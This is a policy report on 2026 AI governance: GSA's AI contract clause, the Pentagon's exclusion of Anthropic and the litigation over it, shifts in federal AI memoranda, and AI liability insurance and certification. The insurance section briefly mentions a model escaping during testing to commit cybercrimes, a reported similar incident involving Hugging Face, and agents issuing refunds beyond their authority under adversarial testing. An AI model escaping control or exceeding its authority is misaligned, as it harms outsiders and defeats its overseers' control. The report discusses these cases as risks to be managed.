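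*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reviews more than 75 comments on the rule. Palantir, which supplies software platforms that can run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw it. The company argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that a platform provider can't answer for models it doesn't control. Nvidia argued that developers who publish open models for anyone to download may never see government data or know that an agency uses their model, so they could not meet the conditions and the rule would shut their models out. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the practical problem they described is real.

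On 28 September GSA issued a third version as a class deviation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the changes.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature |
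| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors maximise use of American-controlled models | Foreign-control terms remain, but need not be passed down for fully open models |
| Suppliers below the prime contractor | Prime contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties follow subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutral output | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Must ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
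| Cost of removing a system after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to the catalogue on 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is supposed to follow, but GSA has given no date.

The final text includes ideas that some commenters proposed. Nvidia wrote that obligations should follow the data, and the final terms take that approach. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test for when information reveals how the government works, and GSA adopted a very similar one.

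Civil liberties groups also got part of what they asked for. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects their reactions. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined a letter against the neutrality principles, most of which GSA then cut. Contractors must still document, if asked, how they test against those principles, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose products they disliked. The government may also now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem.

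All three versions of the clause mainly protect the government as buyer against leaked data, foreign control, dependence on one vendor, and misleading or slanted answers to officials. The government's right to test for bias gives some protection to people whose benefit claims a model helps decide, but they generally can't enforce a contract between an agency and its supplier. The clause contains almost nothing about the disasters covered by California's legislation, apart from the duty to report weakened guardrails.

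### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

On 6 March, the day GSA released the first draft of its AI clause, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the dispute with Anthropic as background to the clause. The demand that AI be available for any lawful use was central to both.

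Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes what happened next from the later court opinion:

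- In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept such a term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received the notice by email the next day.
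- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Anthropic publicly explained its refusal on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values. He also said the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

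The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. Eastman (2026), sympathetic to Hegseth, argues in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the central issue is dependence, and that the military should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

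On the Pentagon's account, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should be able to stop it. If the department had no plans for either use, the prohibitions would have restricted it little in practice. But someone has to decide whether a particular system counts as autonomous, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to make that decision. Accepting "lawful" as the limit would have required Anthropic to trust that the law ruled out the uses it feared, and its complaint was that the law did not.

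The department could have let the contract lapse and bought another model. A supply chain risk designation goes further because it also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The department argued that Claude in a contractor's system creates the same dependence as Claude in its own. Critics saw the designation as punishment for Anthropic's refusal.

Hegseth relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the supply chain risk designations (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

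The other designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the act. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

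Congress passed the 2018 act amid worries about Russian and Chinese suppliers. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate the product to spy on its users or disrupt its use. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" fit poorly with a company that negotiates limits in a contract and explains them in public. But "otherwise manipulate" and "disrupt" are broader, and a developer that runs its model as a service has some power to change or withhold it.

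On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. CCIA, a technology industry association, also considers the ruling broad, and complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

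The full court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Unless it reverses this panel too, the exclusion stands, regardless of what the judge in San Francisco decided about the other designation.

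### Why the limits were in a contract

Weapons and surveillance are subjects for legislation or treaties, so a company's terms of service are a strange place to argue about them. The argument ended up there mainly because the other forums had largely left these subjects out.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The exemption depends on use, so if a company built a target-recognition system for an army and then sold it to the police, the Act would cover the police version. EU legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. But the international talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly, and frustrated campaigners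 have threatened to abandon them. Negotiators in each forum could say that another was better placed to handle the subject, and none of the forums had produced a binding limit.

Trade agreements have similar gaps. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including action on arms supplies for its military. The WTO's agreement on government procurement has its own exception for purchases needed for national security or defence, and digital trade chapters usually leave out government purchasing. These treaties protect foreign sellers from governments, so even without the exceptions they would not protect a person under surveillance.

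When the dispute began, no federal statute banned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, which requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior officials to review some weapons before development. The directive doesn't always require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

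More law covers surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 restrict the government's power to search Americans or intercept their communications, often by requiring a court order. Neither clearly stops an agency from buying location data that brokers sell to anyone. Legislators wrote these rules when reading millions of records took an impractical number of analysts. An agency can now use an AI model to read that many records without breaking any of these rules.

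An "all lawful uses" term is only as strict as the law behind it, which is not very strict in this area. Anthropic could still set its own limits because the government needed its permission to use Claude. A contract was a convenient way to set these limits but a weak one, because they bound only one customer of one company, the public had no part in writing them, and the Pentagon could look for a supplier that imposed fewer limits.

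In early 2026, GSA and the Pentagon wanted nearly the same contract wording, but only the Pentagon kept insisting on it. Procedure may partly explain the difference. GSA proposed its terms publicly to the whole industry, which objected together, while Anthropic faced the Pentagon's demand alone and had three days to answer. But a military buyer also cares more than a pensions office does about whether a supplier might refuse in an emergency, so the two agencies might have differed under any procedure.

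### One purchasing system under two presidents

In March 2024, President Biden's Office of Management and Budget issued M-24-10, a memorandum that singled out AI affecting people's rights or safety, such as systems that help decide benefit claims or run parts of the electricity grid. Agencies had until December to adopt minimum safeguards for these systems, obtain a waiver, or stop using them. They had to test each system in realistic conditions. For systems that affected rights, they also had to check for and reduce discrimination, consult the groups affected, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a human review.

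That autumn a second memorandum, M-24-18, told agencies how to write such concerns into contracts, along with terms on data and on avoiding dependence on one vendor. It applied to purchases that agencies opened for bids on or after 23 March 2025. On 3 April, less than two weeks after that date, the OMB under President Donald Trump replaced both memoranda.

The replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept more than that haste suggests. OMB merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and still required agencies to test systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, maintain human oversight and let affected people appeal. It also kept the terms on data and vendor dependence. OMB added a preference for American AI and removed the specific duties to look for discrimination and to tell people when AI had played a part in a decision.

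The July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* introduced the neutrality requirement. In December, OMB published guidance on how to carry it out and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies. GSA's neutrality terms follow from that guidance.

Bias remained a concern, but its meaning changed. Under the 2024 rules, the typical failure was a system that wrongly rejected more disability claims from Black applicants than from white ones. Under the 2026 clause, it is a chatbot that gives an official a one-sided account of immigration policy. A system could pass either test and fail the other. Civil rights law still applies to the agency in both cases, but the purchasing rules no longer direct officials to check for such racial disparities in the same way.

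The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 told OMB to make sure that AI contracts address privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and the security of government data. Both administrations worked under that law. The data terms barely changed between them, but the weight given to civil rights fell sharply, which Congress had not asked for. The most likely reason is that any administration wants to keep its data and be able to change suppliers, whereas protecting outsiders from the government's decisions depends on whether its leaders care about doing so.

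The president therefore had a lot of control over which harms to the public counted, and much less over the rest. Even the neutrality rule, which had an executive order behind it, went from requiring suppliers to ensure compliance to requiring only "reasonable efforts". Tillipman attributed the change to the requirement being technically and contractually unworkable. A supplier can't guarantee that every sentence a model produces is politically neutral, and some companies had warned that they might look for government business outside GSA. Suppliers had no equivalent reason to resist the president's decision to drop the search for discrimination, since it spared them work.

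A single change of president is limited evidence, and the technology changed at the same time. The 2024 memoranda covered generative AI, but their main safeguards suit systems that score or sort people. By 2026 agencies were buying chatbots and agents, and any administration would have needed rules about what these systems write. A different president might have set rules on accuracy or safety but not on whether the systems were "woke".

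Military and intelligence uses stayed mostly outside the civilian memoranda under both presidents. Biden issued a separate framework for national security agencies in October 2024, which prohibited, among other things, removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Like the civilian memoranda, that framework was executive policy, which a later president can withdraw without Congress. Trump's OMB took about ten weeks to replace Biden's civilian memoranda. GSA can also rescind its clause with a memo until it completes a formal rulemaking.

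## Insurance exclusions and certified cover for AI

GSA's AI clause applies only to companies that sell to the federal government. Insurers can change the terms on which almost any business uses AI, and they seldom consult the public first. Many businesses will notice the change only when they renew a policy or when the insurer declines to pay after an accident.

In January 2026 Verisk, an American company that drafts standard wordings for insurers, released three optional forms that exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from ordinary business liability cover. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, announced in February its first policy for an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as issuing a refund, with little human supervision. AIUC had already written its own safety standard for such agents.

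### How an insurer can regulate

An insurer that has promised to pay for a customer's accidents wants fewer of them. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue have compared insurers to regulators for this reason, since both have to work out how harm comes about and which precautions are worth having. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brings their work together with that of their critics and applies it to AI. Trout works for AIUC, though two research organisations, and not the company, funded the article. Insurers have several ways of influencing what a customer does:

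- **Pricing.** American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the premium of a riskier one.
- **Conditions.** Cyber insurers often won't cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password.
- **Monitoring and audits.** Some American drivers let their insurer track how they drive in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and one study found that they became 30 percent safer once the tracking started.
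- **Refusal.** An insurer can turn a customer away, exclude a type of loss, or reject a claim because the customer broke the policy's terms.
- **Shared data and research.** American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Insurers were running such tests long before the federal regulator, and they later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

A customer who dislikes an insurer's conditions can go to another insurer or go without cover, unless a law or a business partner requires it. A liability insurer also has no reason to care about a kind of harm if nobody can sue its customer for it.

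### Why it often fails

Insurance can make people careless, because somebody else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard, and it tends to grow with the amount of cover. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their inspections, prices and conditions outweigh it. Everyone agrees that this sometimes happens, but not on how often. Sceptics, including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, have collected many cases in which insurers underpriced cover to win business, failed to cooperate with one another, or settled for box-ticking.

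One problem is that a liability insurer pays for successful claims rather than for harm, so it can save money by making customers safer or by making them harder to sue. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers selling employment cover mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits, and did much less to promote the fair workplaces that the law was meant to produce. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about security failures, which protects the customer in court but makes it harder for everyone else to learn from the failure.

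Insurers also need losses they can count, preferably soon after the mistake that caused them. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the wave of lawsuits came decades later. By then some of the companies no longer existed, and higher premiums could no longer prevent the exposure.

Competition can discourage insurers from making customers safer. If one insurer spends money reducing a customer's risk, a rival can offer that customer a cheaper policy the next year and benefit from the lower risk. In a new market, insurers may also underprice policies to gain customers and claims data before anyone else does. Cooperation is easier with few insurers, and three companies represent about 80 percent of the car insurance market behind the crash-test institute. But a single insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer not to raise the usual standard of care, because courts often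 judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry.

AI is difficult to insure on nearly all these counts. It changes quickly, there are few past claims to study, and courts have decided little about who is liable. Based on cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to tell a careful AI company from a reckless one.

### Verisk's three forms

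Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business harms outsiders. Coverage A deals with bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B with "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. Until recently these policies hardly mentioned AI, so insurers might have to pay for AI accidents they had not excluded. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s.

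Verisk's forms, which carry the name of its subsidiary ISO, let an insurer end the silence. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for independent insurance agents, describes what each removes:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, so it affects both Coverage A and Coverage B.
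- CG 40 48 affects only Coverage B. A business whose policy carries this form is still covered if generative AI contributes to a physical injury.
- CG 35 08 belongs to a separate kind of cover, for products a business has sold and work it has finished. It removes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

All three define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". The definition has no threshold for size or danger, so it covers a florist's chatbot as well as a frontier model.

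Insurers asked for a way to deal with the new risk, so Verisk's specialists wrote the forms, taking their definition from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators. That account does not mention injured customers, who have the most to lose if a small business turns out to be uninsured. The standard wording saves insurers from drafting their own, but they do not have to use it. To use it, an insurer files the form with the insurance regulator in each state concerned.

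A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion form, but the insurer may then attach it to every policy, only to those of customers it considers risky, or to none. The evidence on adoption is mostly about filings. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers were filing increasingly often and that she expected them to adopt some version of an AI exclusion quickly. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, reported great interest but did not know how many insurers were using them. McMullin added that widespread use might not become clear until policies came up for renewal, and that insurers had a reason to hold back because customers now use AI everywhere and may prefer a competitor without the exclusion.

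Bolder forecasts deserve some suspicion. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the forms immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells cover for the gap the forms create. The broker Gallagher reported that AI-related lawsuits rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, which helps explain why insurers are nervous. According to an editor's note in Carrier Management, that data also came from Testudo. The reported rise may well be accurate, but it began from a low number of lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to how much insurers will have to pay.

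Some insurers wrote their own, harsher exclusions. Berkley drafted an "absolute" one for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The wording closely follows the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act. European legislators wanted a broad definition so that their law would cover many systems, but in Berkley's exclusion the same breadth removes cover for many losses, possibly including those from a spam filter or a sales forecast.

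Insurers can also narrow cover without adding an explicit AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick's guide for business insurance buyers, *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, warns that insurers may change a definition, ask new questions on an application, or read an old limitation more strictly. The customer may discover the change only after making a claim. So even a complete count of Verisk's forms in use would understate how far insurers have withdrawn.

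### One chatbot under four policies

Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts a generative AI chatbot on its website, and three things go wrong in a year. The chatbot tells a customer that two drain cleaners are safe to mix, and the fumes damage her lungs. It tells another customer that a rival shop sells counterfeit tools, and the rival sues for defamation. It also offers 400 people a discount that doesn't exist, and they demand the money. The table shows the likely result for each claim under an ordinary general liability policy, the same policy with each of two Verisk forms added, and the specialist cover that Testudo announced.

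| Loss | No AI exclusion | With CG 40 48 | With CG 40 47 | Testudo's cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from fumes | Probably covered | Probably covered | Excluded | Covered as bodily injury |
| Defamation of the rival | Probably covered | Excluded | Excluded | Covered as defamation |
| Invented discount | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered as a financial loss from a misstatement |

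General liability insurance did not cover the discount, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The chain would have to claim on its professional liability cover, if it had any.

The customer with damaged lungs has the most at stake. If she wins $300,000 and the policy includes CG 40 47, the chain pays the damages and its own legal fees. A large chain can afford that, but a family with two shops might go bankrupt and leave her with only part of the money. The chain could still dispute the exclusion by arguing that the injury arose from a misleading label on the bottle and that the chatbot merely repeated it. Jones Day notes that courts are supposed to read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. But McMullin knew of no leading case on these AI exclusions, so a business can't be sure how a court would read "arising out of".

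An older chatbot that chooses from scripted answers would probably fall outside the definition, because it was not trained on data. The same bad advice from a shop assistant would also remain covered. Fenwick notes that cover has usually depended on the kind of legal claim, regardless of the technology involved. The new forms make it depend on the technology as well, so two customers with the same injury may have different chances of compensation depending on who or what advised them.

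An exclusion is a crude form of regulation, because the chain now bears the whole loss and may test the chatbot or switch it off as a result. But its insurer no longer has any reason to ask about the chatbot, offer a discount for testing it, or learn from its mistakes. Losing cover may also do little to change the behaviour of a small firm that could not pay a large judgment anyway.

### A standard written by an insurance start-up

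AIUC offers to pay for some AI losses if someone has checked the system first. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the company launched with $15 million from investors. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, led the investment, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee. Another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

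The company's standard, AIUC-1, draws on the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It is voluntary and, according to Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026), covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and societal risk. The law firm Orrick, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, helped develop it. Its consortium has more than 60 members. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose writer is a member, counts more than 50 safeguards in the standard and names Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the other members. The members it names are all companies, which is similar to the make-up of JTC 21, but AIUC-1 lacks the legal force of a harmonised standard.

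AIUC explained how the safeguards fit together in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world. The example is an agent that might issue a refund without authority. Under the standard, the agent may use only approved tools (control D003.1) and must stay within limits on the rate or value of transactions (D003.2). The system logs every tool use (D003.3), and sensitive actions may also require a person's approval (D003.4). A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data (D004.1).

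These controls are much more specific than the measures in the European code of practice. For example, a tester can check whether an agent with a $500 refund limit will pay out $5,000. The standard can be this precise because it covers one configured product at a time. Testing against it therefore doesn't show whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon if asked through another product.

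Certification lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. According to Schellman, an audit firm, the tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers evidence and writes the report. A fixed timetable suits buildings better than software, because a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. In its submission, AIUC advised banks to reassess an agent after any material change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. That is harder to enforce than quarterly testing, since the customer has to notice the change and report it.

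The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) issued its first policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy is backed by traditional insurers and covers financial losses from data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It can be the first only among policies for AI agents, because Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, and Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, had already introduced cover for generative AI. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million.

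Lower premiums are supposed to reward safer agents, as they reward drivers for buying cars with airbags. Kvist told Goldman that agents which pass the audit could get better terms. He was predicting this seven months before the ElevenLabs policy, and a seller's prediction is weak evidence of a discount. Vendors may seek certification to win customers rather than to get cheaper cover. Large companies hesitate to buy agents they can't inspect, so a certificate could pay for itself by winning a contract. Since June 2026, companies already listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry have been able to display AIUC-1 certification there (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

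AIUC has a conflict of interest. Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and compares it to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses, whereas a rating agency lost nothing directly when a bond failed. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. Other insurers back its policies, and if they carry most of the risk, AIUC still earns its fees when it certifies a bad agent. Those insurers have money at stake and could check AIUC's work if they understand AI agents well enough.

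### Cover without an audit

Testudo's policy covers financial losses caused by AI errors, infringement and defamation, bodily injury, property damage, and unintended disclosure of protected information, so it would fill much of the gap that CG 40 47 leaves. It is meant for businesses that use a vendor's AI, like the hardware chain. At launch, Testudo did not cover companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, because it believed other policies already covered them.

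Big I reports that buyers of Testudo's policy would not face invasive or time-consuming audits. Testudo monitors lawsuits and reports on how exposed each business is, so it may still charge some businesses more than others. But a business could buy the policy without changing how it tests its chatbot. The policy would then provide money to compensate injured customers, but customers would be about as likely to be injured as before. Businesses that prefer a quick policy to an inspection could choose Testudo over AIUC, whose approach is stricter.

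Trout sees the new products, including Munich Re's and Armilla's, as evidence that the market for ordinary AI losses is beginning to work. Vendors want to show that their systems are reliable, customers want an independent check, and insurers can charge for providing one. He therefore questions whether legislators need to intervene in that part of the market, and says California's Senate Bill 813 of 2025, on private regulatory organisations for AI, now looks harder to justify. This conclusion suits his employer, AIUC, which competes in that market, but the economic argument behind it does not depend on where he works.

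### Harms that nobody can claim for

An insurer can deal with a harm only if someone suffers a loss, knows who caused it, and has a legal right to be paid. A customer whose bank details leaked meets these conditions, as does a job applicant who can show that hiring software discriminated against her. Employment cover may apply to discrimination claims like hers.

Other harms never become claims. Trout's example is the slow closure of American newsrooms. Advertising technology, social media and changing business models all contributed, so nobody can say which company should pay whom. The manipulation of large populations, one of the four risks that signatories of the European code must assess, has the same problem. An agent might shift the views of a million people slightly without causing any of them a loss they could claim. AIUC-1 includes societal risk among its six areas, so a tester can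 look for some of these effects, but a policy on the same agent still pays only for claims. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to press hard on that part of the audit.

Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers wrote these exclusions long before AI was a concern, because losses that large could ruin them. The exclusions overlap heavily with the disasters SB 53 addresses, which is one reason the companies most likely to cause such a disaster have little cover for it. Even AIUC advertises a maximum of only $50 million in cover, a twentieth of the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage.

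Deliberate misuse is also hard to insure. Someone who builds a biological weapon can't insure against the consequences. The developer whose model helped might be liable for negligence and could insure against that, but insurers have struggled with losses that criminals cause. Attackers adapt to defences, and cover for ransom payments can encourage more attacks.

### Trout's two-step test

Trout proposes a test for when insurance reduces harm. The first step is to assess how far companies' incentives fall short of getting them to take the right amount of care, because an insurer can't improve on a company that already does. The second is to assess whether insurers in that market would work to make customers safer.

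If an AI product harms the people who buy it, customers complain and competitors take advantage, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Outsiders have no such influence. Trout therefore sees the greatest potential for insurance in rare, very large accidents that hurt non-customers. In December 2025 he gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's models did something similar to Hugging Face the following summer, though with no known loss on the scale he had in mind.

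He then lists reasons why AI developers may take too little care over such accidents:

- They are racing for market share, and preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. About 70 percent of the machine learning researchers in one survey wanted safety research to have more priority.
- Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use the results for free.
- One company's disaster could damage the whole industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979, but each company gains by letting others pay for caution.
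- The government might rescue an industry it considers vital.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, especially about dangers they have never seen.

Trout had expected the main problem to be that developers could not pay for a disaster and so had less to lose than their victims. Lawyers call such companies judgment-proof. He compared developers' finances with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that a single company can insure. Many start-ups probably could not pay, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Because the largest developers could pay, he concluded that compulsory insurance would do more about the race and the overconfidence than about developers' inability to pay. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025, and some have grown much larger since, which if anything strengthens his conclusion.

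Insurers do most to prevent losses when a few large customers hold big policies, when liability law is clear, and when the insurer specialises. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Mutuals, which are owned by their customers, have the best record because the customers keep the savings when accidents fall. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent leaks was sometimes associated with more pollution, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seemed to reduce them.

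Without government intervention, insurers will not offer this kind of cover for AI disasters and developers will not demand it. Trout concludes that legislators would have to mandate it, but that most mandates would achieve little.

| | The mandate Trout warns against | The mandate he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
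| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophic risks that insurers may not exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including a company's own insurance subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, and no subsidiary that insures only its parent |

Under the first mandate, general insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in, and the largest AI companies would insure themselves. Under the second, Trout expects the market to fail at first. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and he doubts that many would go far above $500 million. At 10 percent, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year. Cyber insurance usually costs half a percent of the limit or less.

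The government would then press developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it would threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool, which would charge more. Either the mutual or the pool would probably become the only insurer for these risks, so it could fund safety research without rivals benefiting. Developers could lend it engineers to ease the shortage of expertise.

Trout takes this design from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited and clarified liability for nuclear accidents, made insurance compulsory and promised government money above the private cover. Insurers then pooled their resources. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth.

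The operators of Three Mile Island were already insured when the accident happened. The industry created its inspection body and its mutual insurer afterwards, and both were backed by a federal regulator that could revoke a plant's licence. Trout reports this history and reads it as a point in favour of mutuals, but it could equally mean that insurance works best alongside a strong regulator. California's SB 53 doesn't create a licence that the state could revoke, and it doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

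Other scholars want a different kind of obligation. Gabriel Weil, who is more concerned about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, would have insurance start only after a developer has exhausted its own assets, so that the developer has more to lose. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for whatever the company at fault can't pay. Nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, with payments due only after an accident. Trout notes that it did not lead them to police one another until Three Mile Island.

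In response to Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts, Trout concedes that insurers may never measure precisely how safe a developer is. He argues that they could still require particular protections and charge more as a company's operations grow, which might slow a reckless release. He also acknowledges that effective private rules could leave governments without expertise of their own, but replies that governments sometimes adopt rules that insurers developed, as happened with airbags. His model predicts the direction of effects but not their size, so a legislator can't use it to judge whether the benefits would justify premiums on this scale.

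### Government backing

Some losses would exceed what private insurers could pay. Governments usually step in after a disaster whether or not they promised to, and companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. Trout would prefer that the government commit to covering these losses in advance and charge for the cover. A premium that rose with the risk would work like a tax on it, and the money could fund safety work.

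The American precedents are mixed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, many insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised prices sharply. The government then agreed to share future losses, and private cover returned. But it charged insurers nothing in advance and did not base later charges on risk, and a comparison with other rich countries found signs that American insurers had become less careful as a result. The national flood insurance programme does charge premiums, but has had trouble setting them high enough.

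Insurers can price only the dangers they have thought of. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout suggests that a mandate should require the insurer to search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government.

Some AI researchers consider human extinction possible, and insurance could not compensate anyone for it. Trout accepts that this risk is uninsurable, and hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce it. A government premium for extinction risk would serve only to make dangerous work more expensive, and officials would have to set it without data from past claims. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help them.

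## Source code clauses in trade agreements

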